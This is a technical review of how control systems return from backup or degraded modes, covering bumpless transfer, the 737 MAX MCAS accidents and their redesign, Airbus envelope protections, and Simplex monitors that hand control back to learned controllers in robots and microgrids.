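| Set at the moment of return | 3° | 4° | 0° |

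A common rule of thumb sets the tracking time equal to the integral time, which is the proportional gain divided by the integral gain, or 2 seconds here. Caparroz and colleagues tested that rule for recovery from temporary disturbances that push an actuator to its limit. In simulations of a simple delayed process, the best tracking time was always shorter than the integral time, by an amount that depended mainly on how far the disturbance exceeded the actuator's range. Suppose countering a disturbance requires 10 degrees of extra elevator. If the actuator can supply 8, then by their simpler formula for a fast controller, the controller should reset the integrator at once. If the actuator can supply only 2, the formula gives a tracking time of about 0.77 times the integral time.

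The review also cites earlier work in which a very short tracking time reset the integrator too quickly and made control much worse. That risk applies when a controller is in command and briefly reaches a limit. While the backup is in command, the normal controller can follow it quickly without affecting the machine, so a designer can use a short tracking time until the return and a longer one afterward.

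Controllers with more internal state than a single integrator need a more general method. *$\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes two controllers that run in parallel, one for maximum power and one for following a power target. The incoming controller starts at the switch from the internal state that best fits the turbine's actual recent inputs and outputs.

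Another solution is for each controller to calculate only changes in the command, which a single shared integrator adds up. A switch then affects the next change but not the present command. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrates this with a standard controller and one that estimates and cancels disturbances. The system switched between the two without a jump, both in steady state and during a transient.

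But a smooth handover can be unsafe. If the backup has been passing on a pilot's nose-up command close to a stall, a normal law that starts from the same command will at first continue towards the stall. Bumpless transfer should therefore apply to the ordinary part of the control law, while envelope protection acts at full strength from the first step. The system should not return to the normal law while the data used by the protection are still in doubt.

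### Whether smooth handover makes switching limits unnecessary

A jump in the command can push the machine back over the fallback limit, so removing the jump also removes one cause of repeated switching. Skogestad (2026) writes in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* that designers of process controls sometimes add a dead band or a dwell time to prevent chattering, but that "it is usually not necessary" with a good anti-windup scheme.

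One of his examples is a cow barn, where a fan has to keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. Each limit has its own controller, and selectors pass on the largest or smallest of their commands. On a cold day, the controller for the lower temperature limit slows the fan. When the weather warms up, the selector returns to the normal fan speed without a separate return rule. It switches when the two commands are equal, so the fan speed does not jump. Tracking keeps the inactive controllers from winding up.

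Skogestad simulated a more complicated version with a heater and additional limits, in which the outdoor temperature changed in steps between −40 and 15 °C. The transitions were smooth. One-minute measurement delays made almost no difference, and three-minute delays caused only minor oscillations.

Some control systems need a gap between the thresholds at which different controllers act. In a gas separator, one controller holds the pressure at 70 bar by changing the compressor speed, and another takes over at 71 bar by closing the feed valve. In one simulation, both were active at once and held the pressure at about 70.5 bar. This delayed an increase in the feed but limited the pressure, which rose to almost 73 bar without the second controller. A wider gap would keep the two controllers from interfering with each other.

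Skogestad's claim rests on simulations and more than 60 years of industrial experience, not on a proof of stability. He acknowledges that noisy measurements can cause chattering with some settings, and that such systems can even behave chaotically. *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems*, by Ponce, Carmona and colleagues, studies systems made of two stable parts whose motions agree exactly at the boundary between them. These systems can be unstable even though nothing jumps at the switch. The two controllers in the example by Nakamura and colleagues have no integrators, so anti-windup would not have helped them either.

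A controller can use a dwell time and a smooth handover together. *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024) combines bumpless transfer with an average dwell time, which permits a few quick switches as long as the time between switches is long enough on average. In simulations of a voltage converter, the average dwell time supported the stability guarantee, and bumpless transfer smoothed a command whose oscillations could have burned out components.

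The barn also differs from an aircraft that has lost its air data because its temperature and carbon dioxide change over several minutes and all its controllers use working sensors. After a sensor fault, the readings may jump, so two controllers' commands can diverge from one time step to the next. For slow processes with working sensors, a designer can start with anti-windup and add a dwell time only if simulations show chattering. A return after a sensor fault still needs the lockout counter, because a smooth handover doesn't stop a faulty sensor from failing again.

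## Dividing authority over the return between pilot and automation

Besides setting the tests, thresholds and timers for a return to full protection, a designer has to decide whether the pilot or the automation orders it. An automatic return may restart a function that the pilot has just overridden. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function repeatedly resumed against the pilots' inputs, and 346 people died. If the pilot has to order the return, it depends on someone who may be busy or may not know that it is possible.

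### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the human must know | How fast the human must act |
|---|---|---|
| The system returns and informs the human | Which mode is active, how it responds to the controls and how to disconnect it | Before a wrong return does harm, perhaps within a second or two |
| The system proposes a return and the human consents | Whether the evidence of recovery is sound | No fixed deadline, but protection stays off until they answer |
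| The system returns unless the human vetoes it | That a countdown is running, and whether the evidence is sound | Before the countdown ends |
| Only the human may order a return | That the system is degraded, that a return is possible and safe, and how to order it | Before they need the missing protection |
| Nobody may order a return in flight | Which protections are missing and how to fly without them | No decision to make, but they must fly without protection until landing |

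Consent and veto rules differ only when the human does not answer. The system then stays in the degraded mode under a consent rule and returns to full protection under a veto rule. The designer can choose between them by comparing the expected losses when the crew is silent. In the earlier illustrative example of an airliner in cruise, the loss was 4,800 units for a wrong return and 240 for needlessly staying degraded until landing. If the probability p that the fault persists is 2/7, the expected loss is about 1,370 units for returning without an answer and about 170 for staying, so the system should ask for consent. If better evidence brings p down to 1%, the expected losses are 48 and 238, and a veto rule is better.

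The value of p must be the one for flights on which the crew misses the countdown. Crews are most likely to miss it when several alerts are sounding, and a sensor fault that is still present often causes several alerts. The fault is therefore more likely to still be present on those flights than on the average flight.

A veto also has to stay in effect. If the system prompts again a few seconds later, or acts again without prompting, the human has to keep vetoing for as long as the fault continues, as pilots had to on the original 737 MAX.

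### How MCAS resumed after an override

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they make the control column feel lighter than the certification rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this, according to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020). MCAS works only when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passes a threshold, it tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column.

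MCAS moves the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the largest command takes about nine seconds. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. A pilot could interrupt a command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same stabiliser. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

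A pilot who trimmed for one second re-armed MCAS as fully as one who trimmed until the aircraft was back in balance. The stabiliser's position made no difference either, because each command moved it a further increment from its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

The five-second pause therefore worked like a veto period that the pilots hadn't been told about, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric trim, which also disabled their own trim switches.

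### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS acted repeatedly until the crew used the cutout switches. They then continued to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, was active throughout the flight. After landing, the crew reported some of the faults but did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches.

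The aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air 610 with 189 people on board. When the crew retracted the flaps about two minutes later, the automatic trim pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, although nobody had told them it would. Less than three minutes later they retracted the flaps, and MCAS resumed.

It acted 21 times in about the next five minutes. The crew trimmed nose-up after every command, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose nose-up inputs were mostly shorter. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when the first command in the table began.

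| Local time | Automatic nose-down trim | Stabiliser position afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | 1 s |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 5 s, in two inputs |
| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 2 s |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 2 s |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | – | – |

In the first four rows, the automation trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. His pull on the column rose from about 29 to 42 kilograms. The recording ended at 6:31:54, soon after the descent rate passed 10,000 feet per minute.

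From the second flap retraction to the end of the flight, the crew overrode an automatic command about every 15 seconds. They were also searching for a checklist, answering air traffic control and trying to work out which altitude was correct. The aircraft stayed under control while one pilot held each override long enough. The logic had no provision for treating repeated overrides as a sign that the pilot did not want the command, even after 21 of them.

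### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin telling pilots that the nose-down trim could start again five seconds after they released the trim switches, and that the cutout switches would stop it. Ethiopian Airlines had put the bulletin in its manuals by the time of the second accident, on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the final report on that accident.

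The left angle-of-attack reading became false soon after take-off. The stick shaker started, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings became wrong. He tried three times to engage the autopilot, and it engaged briefly on the third attempt. (The summary states that MCAS requires the autopilot to be engaged, but the FAA's description says it must be disengaged.) Four automatic nose-down commands followed.

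| Command | What came before it | Stabiliser movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False high angle of attack | From 4.6 to 2.1 units in 9 s |
| 2 | Pilot trimmed nose-up and released the switch five seconds earlier | Down to 0.4 units |
| 3 | Pilots trimmed to 2.3 units and released the switches about five seconds earlier | None, because the crew had used the cutout switches |
| 4 | Two brief nose-up inputs, the second about five seconds earlier | From 2.3 to 1.0 units in about 5 s |

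The crew used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still well out of trim. They could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, and the investigators concluded that this would have taken too much force and time. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated from about 305 knots to beyond its 340-knot limit. After about two and a half minutes, the stabiliser responded to the electric trim switches again, so the crew must have restored its power. They made two very short trim inputs, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The aircraft reached 40 degrees nose-down and hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

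The cutout switches gave the crew a veto over MCAS, but they also disabled the powered trim the crew needed to undo its earlier commands. Restoring that trim meant restoring power to MCAS too. A veto should disable only the faulty function and leave the human able to correct its effects.

Investigators disagreed about whether the crew contributed to the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian report gives the repeated MCAS commands as the only probable cause. The US NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and counted their inadequate use of trim and thrust as a further cause. The BEA also thought that the crew's actions had contributed. The first officer on Lion Air 610 had also trimmed too little, which supports the NTSB's view of what would have saved the aircraft. But the NTSB's argument also implies that a single bad sensor made the aircraft's safety depend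 on the crew doing several things in the right order while false warnings continued.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

When designing MCAS, Boeing considered the possibility of an unwanted command and assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond with the column, the electric trim and the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. According to the Ethiopian report, Boeing did not evaluate how other alerts from the same sensor failure would affect the pilots. On both accident flights, the failure set off the stick shaker and corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays before MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

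The FAA commissioned an outside review of the 737 MAX's original certification from a team that included NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures needed updating. The review's chair asked how well certification accounts for multiple alarms and the startle they may cause. He also pointed out that Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then modified it for low speeds, which made a fairly mild function much more aggressive. An assumption that pilots could easily counter the first version may not have held for the second.

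The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed and had not been adequately trained on MCAS. In simulator tests, the original unreliable-airspeed procedure gave pilots an excessive workload. Boeing had also calculated the minimum height for using the autopilot by assuming that a pilot would recognise a failure within half a second. EASA did not find enough evidence for that figure and required the calculation to use a full second.

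*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned paper on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, goes further and argues that the original MCAS broke the rule that an aircraft must remain safe after a single failure without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. It also calls the assumed response times unreasonably short, but this criticism concerns a different and much rarer computer fault. The paper infers the violations from the problems that the FAA later required Boeing to fix, so they are its interpretation of the rules, not a regulator's finding.

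The FAA had generalised too far from one successful flight. After the Lion Air accident, it concluded from the previous night's flight to Jakarta that an average crew with no warning could identify the failure and handle it with existing procedures. Three crews faced this failure in service before the grounding, and only one of them landed. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

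### The redesigned re-arm rule

Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft still needed it to meet the rules on control column forces, but changed the conditions under which the system could activate and reactivate.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | Two, compared with each other |
| Start of a command | Angle of attack is above the threshold | Angle rises from below the threshold to above it, with the flaps up and the pilot flying by hand |
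| Pilot releases the trim switch | MCAS resets and acts again after five seconds | MCAS may finish the remainder of the same command |
| Re-arm condition | Release of the trim switch | Angle falls well below the threshold |
| Sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees | No check | MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
| Repeated commands | Can add up until the column is not enough | Stop while the column alone can still hold the aircraft level |

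The FAA did not have to rely on any one of these changes. The Lion Air sensors differed by 21 degrees, nearly four times the new limit, so the comparison alone would have switched MCAS off. The requirement for a rising angle would probably also have prevented the first command, because the false reading was already high when the flaps came up. If MCAS had still acted, it would have acted only once.

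MCAS now re-arms only after the high angle of attack it is meant to correct has gone away, however often the pilot uses the trim switch. When the angle falls, MCAS removes the nose-down trim it has added. If the pilot has trimmed in the meantime, MCAS removes only what it has added since the pilot's last input, so the pilot's setting becomes the new reference.

With only two sensors, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which. The crew may not be able to tell either, so asking them to choose would add little. MCAS and the related speed trim function therefore shut down once the disagreement has lasted for a set time, and a warning light stays on until the end of the flight. Leaving MCAS latched off does little harm, because EASA's flight tests confirmed that the 737 MAX remains stable without it and can fly and land safely. A wrong return, by contrast, had already proved fatal,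 so the acceptable probability of one is close to zero.

For smaller disagreements, each computer takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. If the right vane shows a steady 2 degrees and the left one swings between −1 and 5, the result stays at 2. An oscillating vane therefore cannot trigger MCAS as long as the other vane is steady.

MCAS still relies on a single sensor in one case. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS continues using the other, with nothing to compare it against. If the second sensor then gives a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees, but only once. The FAA accepted this because it considered two independent failures on one flight extremely improbable. EASA agreed with Boeing on a later improvement to the angle-of-attack data, first for the larger 737-10 and then for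 aircraft already in service.

To enforce the cap on total movement, the computer measures from the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acted. It resets this reference position after one minute of continuous autopilot flight, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle-of-attack threshold. Both periods are much longer than the 15-second cycle on Lion Air 610, so a repeating fault could not keep resetting the reference.

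In the same update, Boeing changed how the autopilot re-engages after a loss of speed. The pilot orders the return, but the automation blocks it while it would be dangerous. In modes that do not protect speed, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stick shaker starts, and the flight director bars disappear. The pilot cannot re-engage the autopilot until the speed has recovered to the top of the caution range, unless they first select a mode that protects speed. After an altitude-hold mode, the bars also return in a speed-protecting mode, whereas on Air France 447 they could reappear with a command to keep climbing.

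### Three crews and the Airbus protections

Airbus pilots have no button that switches envelope protection on or off. In 2014, two crews changed the control law by switching off computers, one to escape a protection that had activated wrongly and the other apparently without realising what would follow. These details need checking against the German and Indonesian investigators' final reports before anyone bases a design on them.

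On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao on autopilot when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze. As at Perpignan, the flight computers rejected the working vane because it disagreed with the two frozen ones, but this time the protection acted when it should not have. The vanes had frozen at an angle below the protection's threshold, which falls as Mach number rises. As the aircraft accelerated, the threshold dropped below the frozen value and the protection pushed the nose down.

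Lowering the nose normally reduces the measured angle of attack, which ends the protection's command. A frozen vane does not respond, so the command continued. The aircraft descended at up to about 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots held it level by keeping the stick back. After consulting technicians on the ground, they switched off air data units. The flight control computers then lacked enough valid sources for normal law and changed to alternate law, which ended the false protection. The crew flew on to Munich.

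The pilots had enough stick authority left to hold the aircraft level while they looked for a solution, but others might not have. In an emergency directive that December, EASA warned that in the worst case even full back stick would not stop the descent, and gave crews a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units. Before the directive, pilots had to know that cutting off data from these units would disable the protection.

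AirAsia 8501, an A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore on 28 December 2014, had a much less serious fault. A cracked solder joint caused repeated warnings about the system that limits rudder movement. After the fourth warning, the recorded data were consistent with someone cutting power to both flight augmentation computers, which control the rudder limits among other functions. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, the controls changed to alternate law, and the rudder moved slightly to the left.

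Nobody corrected the roll for about nine seconds, and the bank reached 54 degrees. The first officer then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 32,000 feet to about 38,000, stalled and fell into the Java Sea with 162 people on board. It stayed in alternate law to the end, so it had no hard limit to prevent the stall.

A reset on the ground could clear the warning safely because the protections weren't needed there, but the same reset in flight, meant to repair one small function, removed them, and the aircraft did not return to normal law. A system can prevent this by blocking resets that would remove protection in flight, or by showing the pilots what they will lose and asking them to confirm. If a reset must remain possible, the designer should also specify how the aircraft returns to normal law afterwards.

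Sometimes pilots only need to know that a protection is active to return to normal control. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe a case from 2000 in which turbulence triggered the angle-of-attack protection on an A340 over the North Atlantic. The protection latched, and the engines went to full go-around thrust. The pilots did not touch the stick for 18 seconds. The aircraft climbed from 36,000 to 38,400 feet, at up to about 6,000 feet per minute, and came dangerously close to an A330 at 37,000 feet. A slight push on the stick would have restored the ordinary control law, but the crew had no reason to push because no sound or message indicated that the protection had engaged.

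### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's normal law sets hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have soft limits, which resist the pilot but which the pilot can override. On the 777, the pilot cannot trim the aircraft to fly below a minimum speed, so to fly slower the pilot must keep pulling on the column. Closer to the stall, the automatic trim also stops helping.

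Hard limits are most valuable when the pilot is wrong or has no time to be careful. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get the highest angle of attack the system allows, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. Hard limits also stop a confused pilot from stalling the aircraft. The crews of Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 held the nose up while a stall warning sounded. A heavier control probably would not have stopped them when the warning did not.

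The argument for soft limits is that sensors can be wrong. The pilot can look at the horizon, the altitude and the other instruments, and may be the only part of the system that can tell a false angle-of-attack reading from a correct one. On Qantas 72, a soft limit would have let the captain oppose the false command immediately.

The safety record supports hard limits in normal flight. Fly-by-wire aircraft, most of them made by Airbus, had none of the stall accidents that Niedermeier and Lambregts counted, and nobody died when protections activated falsely on Qantas 72 and the A321. But the record mostly covers flights with working sensors, so it doesn't show what to do just after a sensor fault, when false data are far more likely.

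A soft limit makes a wrong return less harmful, so the system can return on weaker evidence. In the cruise example, the return was justified only if p was below 4.8%. Suppose the pilot's ability to push through the limit reduces the harm of a wrong return to a tenth, from 4,800 units to 480. The acceptable p then rises to 240 / (240 + 480), or 33%. But a soft limit also prevents fewer stalls. If it removes only half the risk of flying unprotected, the return prevents 120 units of harm instead of 240, and the acceptable p is 120 / (120 + 480), or 20%. The crude estimate of 2/7 for matching airspeeds after pitot icing lies between these two values, so the decision would depend on how often pilots push through the limit by mistake.

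A designer could therefore restore protection in two steps, adding a soft limit soon after the data recover and the hard limit only after a longer confirmation. The A330 has something similar to the first step in alternate 1 law, where the pilot can override the nose-down demand at low speed. The same approach could work for a drone returning to a learned controller, if its operator can see enough to judge when to override.

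A soft limit has to stay overridable for as long as the pilot opposes it. The pilot could reverse any command from the original MCAS with a thumb switch, but the override lasted five seconds, and the force needed on the column grew with each command that the pilot did not fully reverse. A designer who relies on the pilot to overcome a protection that activates falsely has to limit its total effect to what one person can hold with the ordinary controls, and keep the override active until the condition that triggered the protection has actually ended.

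## Handing control back to a learned controller

On an airliner, the crew can oppose a protection that returns wrongly. A robot or power converter with a learned controller often acts too fast for anyone to supervise, so software has to decide when to take control away from the learned controller and when to give it back. In a Simplex architecture, the machine loses only performance while the backup is in control. The rule for handing control back should recover that performance without relying on the learned controller to behave well.

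### How the monitor takes control away

A simulated rover shows how the parts of a Simplex system work together. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, used a neural network to steer it between round obstacles towards a target at up to 0.8 metres per second. Their backup controller first brakes as hard as it can, at a = 1.6 metres per second squared. From a speed v, the rover stops within

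d = v² / (2a)

or 0.2 metres at full speed. The designers added 0.2 metres of clearance and a centimetre for obstacles that protrude between two distance sensors. At full speed, the rover is therefore recoverable as long as the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. At half speed, 0.26 metres is enough. The recoverable region contains every combination of position and speed that passes this test.

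The system repeats the same steps every tenth of a second:

1. The network reads the rover's state and proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor simulates the rover for one time step with that acceleration.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the rover carries out the command.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command, and the backup takes over while the rover is still in a recoverable state.

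The monitor has to predict where the rover will be at the next check, because the rover can travel 8 centimetres before then. If a machine's response is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the machine might reach in one step. It can also shrink the recoverable region by the maximum distance the machine could move in that time. The proof requires only a correct prediction and a backup that works everywhere in the region, so these methods don't depend on the network being good.

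According to Phan and colleagues, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable command in the early Simplex designs stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Engineers originally used the architecture to test new controllers and install software upgrades on running systems, so it was natural to keep the old controller in charge if an upgrade failed. The monitor also treated the new controller as a black box, so it could not determine why the command was bad or correct it. A permanent switch also kept the proof simple, as in the later design by Abate and colleagues.

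That approach suits a test that engineers can stop, but it wastes most of a learned controller's advantage on a long mission. One bad command in the first minute would leave a delivery robot on its slow backup for the rest of the day.

### SOTER returns control inside a stricter set

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, gave a return rule with a safety proof. The designer defines a safe set, which the machine must never leave, and a smaller set inside it called the "safer" set. The monitor runs once every Δ seconds and applies two rules:

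- If the learned controller is in control and any possible commands could take the machine out of the safe set within 2Δ, the monitor switches to the backup.
- If the backup is in control and the machine is in the safer set, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

Otherwise nothing changes. The look-ahead is 2Δ because up to Δ can pass before the monitor next runs, and the backup then needs time to act.

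The proof depends on conditions that the designer has to check in advance. Both controllers must run at least once every Δ, and the backup must keep the machine in the safe set from any state in that set. A machine that starts in the safer set must stay in the safe set for 2Δ, whatever commands it receives. So even if the network issues the worst possible commands immediately after a return, the monitor can still switch to the backup in time. The backup must also eventually bring the machine into the safer set and hold it there for at least Δ. Safety doesn't depend on this last condition, but without it control might never return to the network.

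A longer period Δ makes the system more cautious by keeping the learned controller much farther from walls. At 5 metres per second, a drone covers 1.5 metres during the look-ahead of 2Δ if Δ is 150 milliseconds, but only 0.5 metres if Δ is 50 milliseconds. Shortening Δ or enlarging the safer set lets the learned controller run more of the time, but it also brings the two switching boundaries closer together, so the system may switch more often. Desai and colleagues left this choice to the programmer.

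The drone experiments used the largest safer set that the proof allows, which contains every state from which no commands can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. The same condition determines when the system falls back, so the thresholds for falling back and for returning control were identical. The proof then guarantees the learned controller only one period of Δ before the next possible fallback. Adding hysteresis, a gap between the two thresholds, would require a smaller safer set.

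With the unverified controller alone, the drone flew a four-point course in 10 seconds on average but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller and 14 with the combined system. In 104 hours of simulated flight between random points, the unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

The same drone had a separate module for its battery, with a much wider gap between the thresholds. When the remaining charge might soon be too low for a landing, the module switched to a planner that landed the drone. It switched back only when the charge was above 85%, which meant the battery had been recharged. A small gap would have served no purpose, because a battery does not recover in flight.

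### Predicting whether the network will fall back again

A return rule can be based on what this particular network would do rather than on the worst possible commands. Phan and colleagues call the return "reverse switching" and describe two rules for it. In the more general one, the monitor simulates the machine under the network's control for T time steps and returns control only if no fallback would occur in that time. They set T to ten for an artificial pancreas and for a pendulum balanced on a cart.

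The rover uses a simpler rule based on distance. It returns to the network when the nearest obstacle is at least

m × v_max × Δt + 0.41 metres

away, where v_max is the top speed and Δt the time step. With m = 5, this is 0.81 metres. Even if the network then drives straight at the obstacle at full speed, it cannot trigger another fallback for at least 0.4 seconds. (The paper's general formula for this rule uses the greatest distance to a state that would trigger a fallback. A designer needs the smallest, as in the rover's own rule.)

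Phan and colleagues found that the values of T and the distance made little difference in their simulations. That may not hold for a network whose mistakes build up slowly, because a ten-step simulation that detects commands that fail at once will still miss a drift that takes fifty steps to reach the boundary.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to return control without running a simulation at that moment. A barrier certificate is a function h of the machine's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else. Under the backup controller, h may decrease, but the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as h approaches zero. A machine that starts with a positive h therefore never enters an unsafe state while the backup is in control.

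Their monitor returns control to the network when

h(x) ≥ m η |ḣ(x)|

where ḣ is the rate at which h is changing, η is the control period and m is a number of periods greater than one. All the state variables must also be far enough from their limits to stay inside them for m periods. With η = 3.2 milliseconds and m = 4, the rule looks 12.8 milliseconds ahead. If h is changing by 5 units per second, it must be at least 0.064 before the network may return.

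Damare and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic. It assumes that h will keep changing at its present rate, but that rate results from the backup's commands, and the network's first command may change h faster. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of change, so it delays the return to the network even when the backup is improving the state quickly. Using the largest possible rate would guarantee m periods without a fallback, but the backup would stay in control longer each time.

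They tested the system on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where it had to keep the voltage from solar panels within 3% of 480 volts. When a deliberately bad controller pushed the voltage upward, the monitor switched to the backup about three control periods before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, so the fallback rule was not much more cautious than necessary. In the simplest configuration, the learned controller brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the backup.

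### Returning only near equilibrium

For a machine that should settle at one point, the monitor can measure how far the state is from that point. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. The state x contains the angles of the rod and arm and their speeds. The monitor combines them into a single number:

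V(x) = xᵀ P x

P is a table of weights that the designers choose so that the backup can recover the pendulum from any state with V below 1. These states form a four-dimensional ellipsoid. The backup takes over when V reaches 1, and control returns to the neural network when V falls below 0.1.

Because V grows with the square of the distance, a threshold of 0.1 requires the state to be within 32% of the distance from equilibrium to the boundary, whatever the direction. The return region has 1% of the volume of the full ellipsoid. The thresholds are therefore far apart, but Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by experiment, not from a proof. In the recovery they illustrate, somebody pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup brought it close to equilibrium before the network resumed control. They don't report how often the system switched or a return failed.

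As with the corridor drone in a crosswind, a steady disturbance could keep V above 0.1, and the network would then never resume control.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use a more general version of this rule. If the backup is certified for states with V up to c, control returns when

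V(x) ≤ αc

When α is below 1, this creates a gap between the thresholds. The pendulum's rule corresponds to c = 1 and α = 0.1, and the corridor drone's earlier rule to c = 1 and α = 0.25. The condition replaces a fixed dwell time, so the system waits longer when recovery is slower.

The value of c can vary with conditions. For example, a robot following a path can recover from a larger sideways error on a straight section than in a tight bend. A single region for all conditions has to fit the worst one, so the monitor takes control away too early in the others. Jäger and colleagues calculate regions for different conditions in advance and combine the relevant ones while the robot is moving. Their monitor can also select from several verified backups to speed up recovery or to cover states that one backup could not handle.

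They tested the method in a mathematical simulation, a more realistic simulation and a physical wheeled robot. Its learned controller imitated recorded driving. The system remained safe when they introduced faults, and the monitor's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. These results support the method for following a path at moderate speed, but they do not show that the same regions would hold on a machine with faster or less predictable dynamics.

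| System | Control returns to the network when | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex, rover | The nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away | Simulation |
| Neural Simplex, pancreas and pendulum | Ten simulated steps under the network cause no fallback | Simulation |
| SOTER | No commands could leave the safe set within 2Δ | Simulated and real drones |
| Damare and colleagues | h is at least m control periods' worth of change | Real-time microgrid simulator |
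| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum | V is below 0.1 | Real pendulum |
| Jäger and colleagues | V is at most αc | Simulations and a real robot |

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) certifies a recovery mode by showing that the distance from its planned path shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). The paper analyses a single switch to that mode, but a designer who wants to add a return could use the same bound to predict how long recovery should take. If γ is 0.5 per second, the distance should fall to 32% of its starting value within 2.3 seconds. If recovery takes much longer and no known disturbance explains it, the model is probably wrong, and the system should not return control to the network even after the threshold is met.

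### Retraining the network before it returns

None of these rules changes the network. Phan and colleagues use the time in the backup to correct it, with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network to earn higher rewards. Their procedure has five steps:

1. When the monitor rejects a command, the system stores the command with a large penalty. The rover's penalty is 20,000 points, and reaching the target earns 10,000.
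2. While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands that the machine does not carry out. This is called shadow mode.
3. The system adds small random changes to these commands, simulates each for one time step and gives it a reward or penalty.
4. The learning algorithm updates the network at every time step, using the new examples together with those from the original training.
5. When the return condition holds, the updated network takes over.

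The system can collect examples at any time but updates the network only while the backup is in control, so the network never changes while it is driving. Keeping the original examples makes the updates more stable, because new examples replace them only gradually.

Penalising unrecoverable commands during training is important even when a filter keeps the machine safe. In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained some networks with a filter that replaced every unrecoverable command with one from the backup and recorded only the replacement. When tested on their own, all these networks produced an unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that had been penalised for such commands produced none in 500 steps. Without the penalty, nothing in the training data discouraged the commands that the filter replaced.

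The rover first trained for 5 million steps. It then made 10,000 runs with the monitor in place, and 456 of them included a fallback. The backup controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update. Phan and colleagues measured the effect of these updates by testing each version of the network, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates | After 3 million more steps of ordinary training instead |
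|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 | 879 |
| Would have caused a fallback | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 | 78 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 | 43 |

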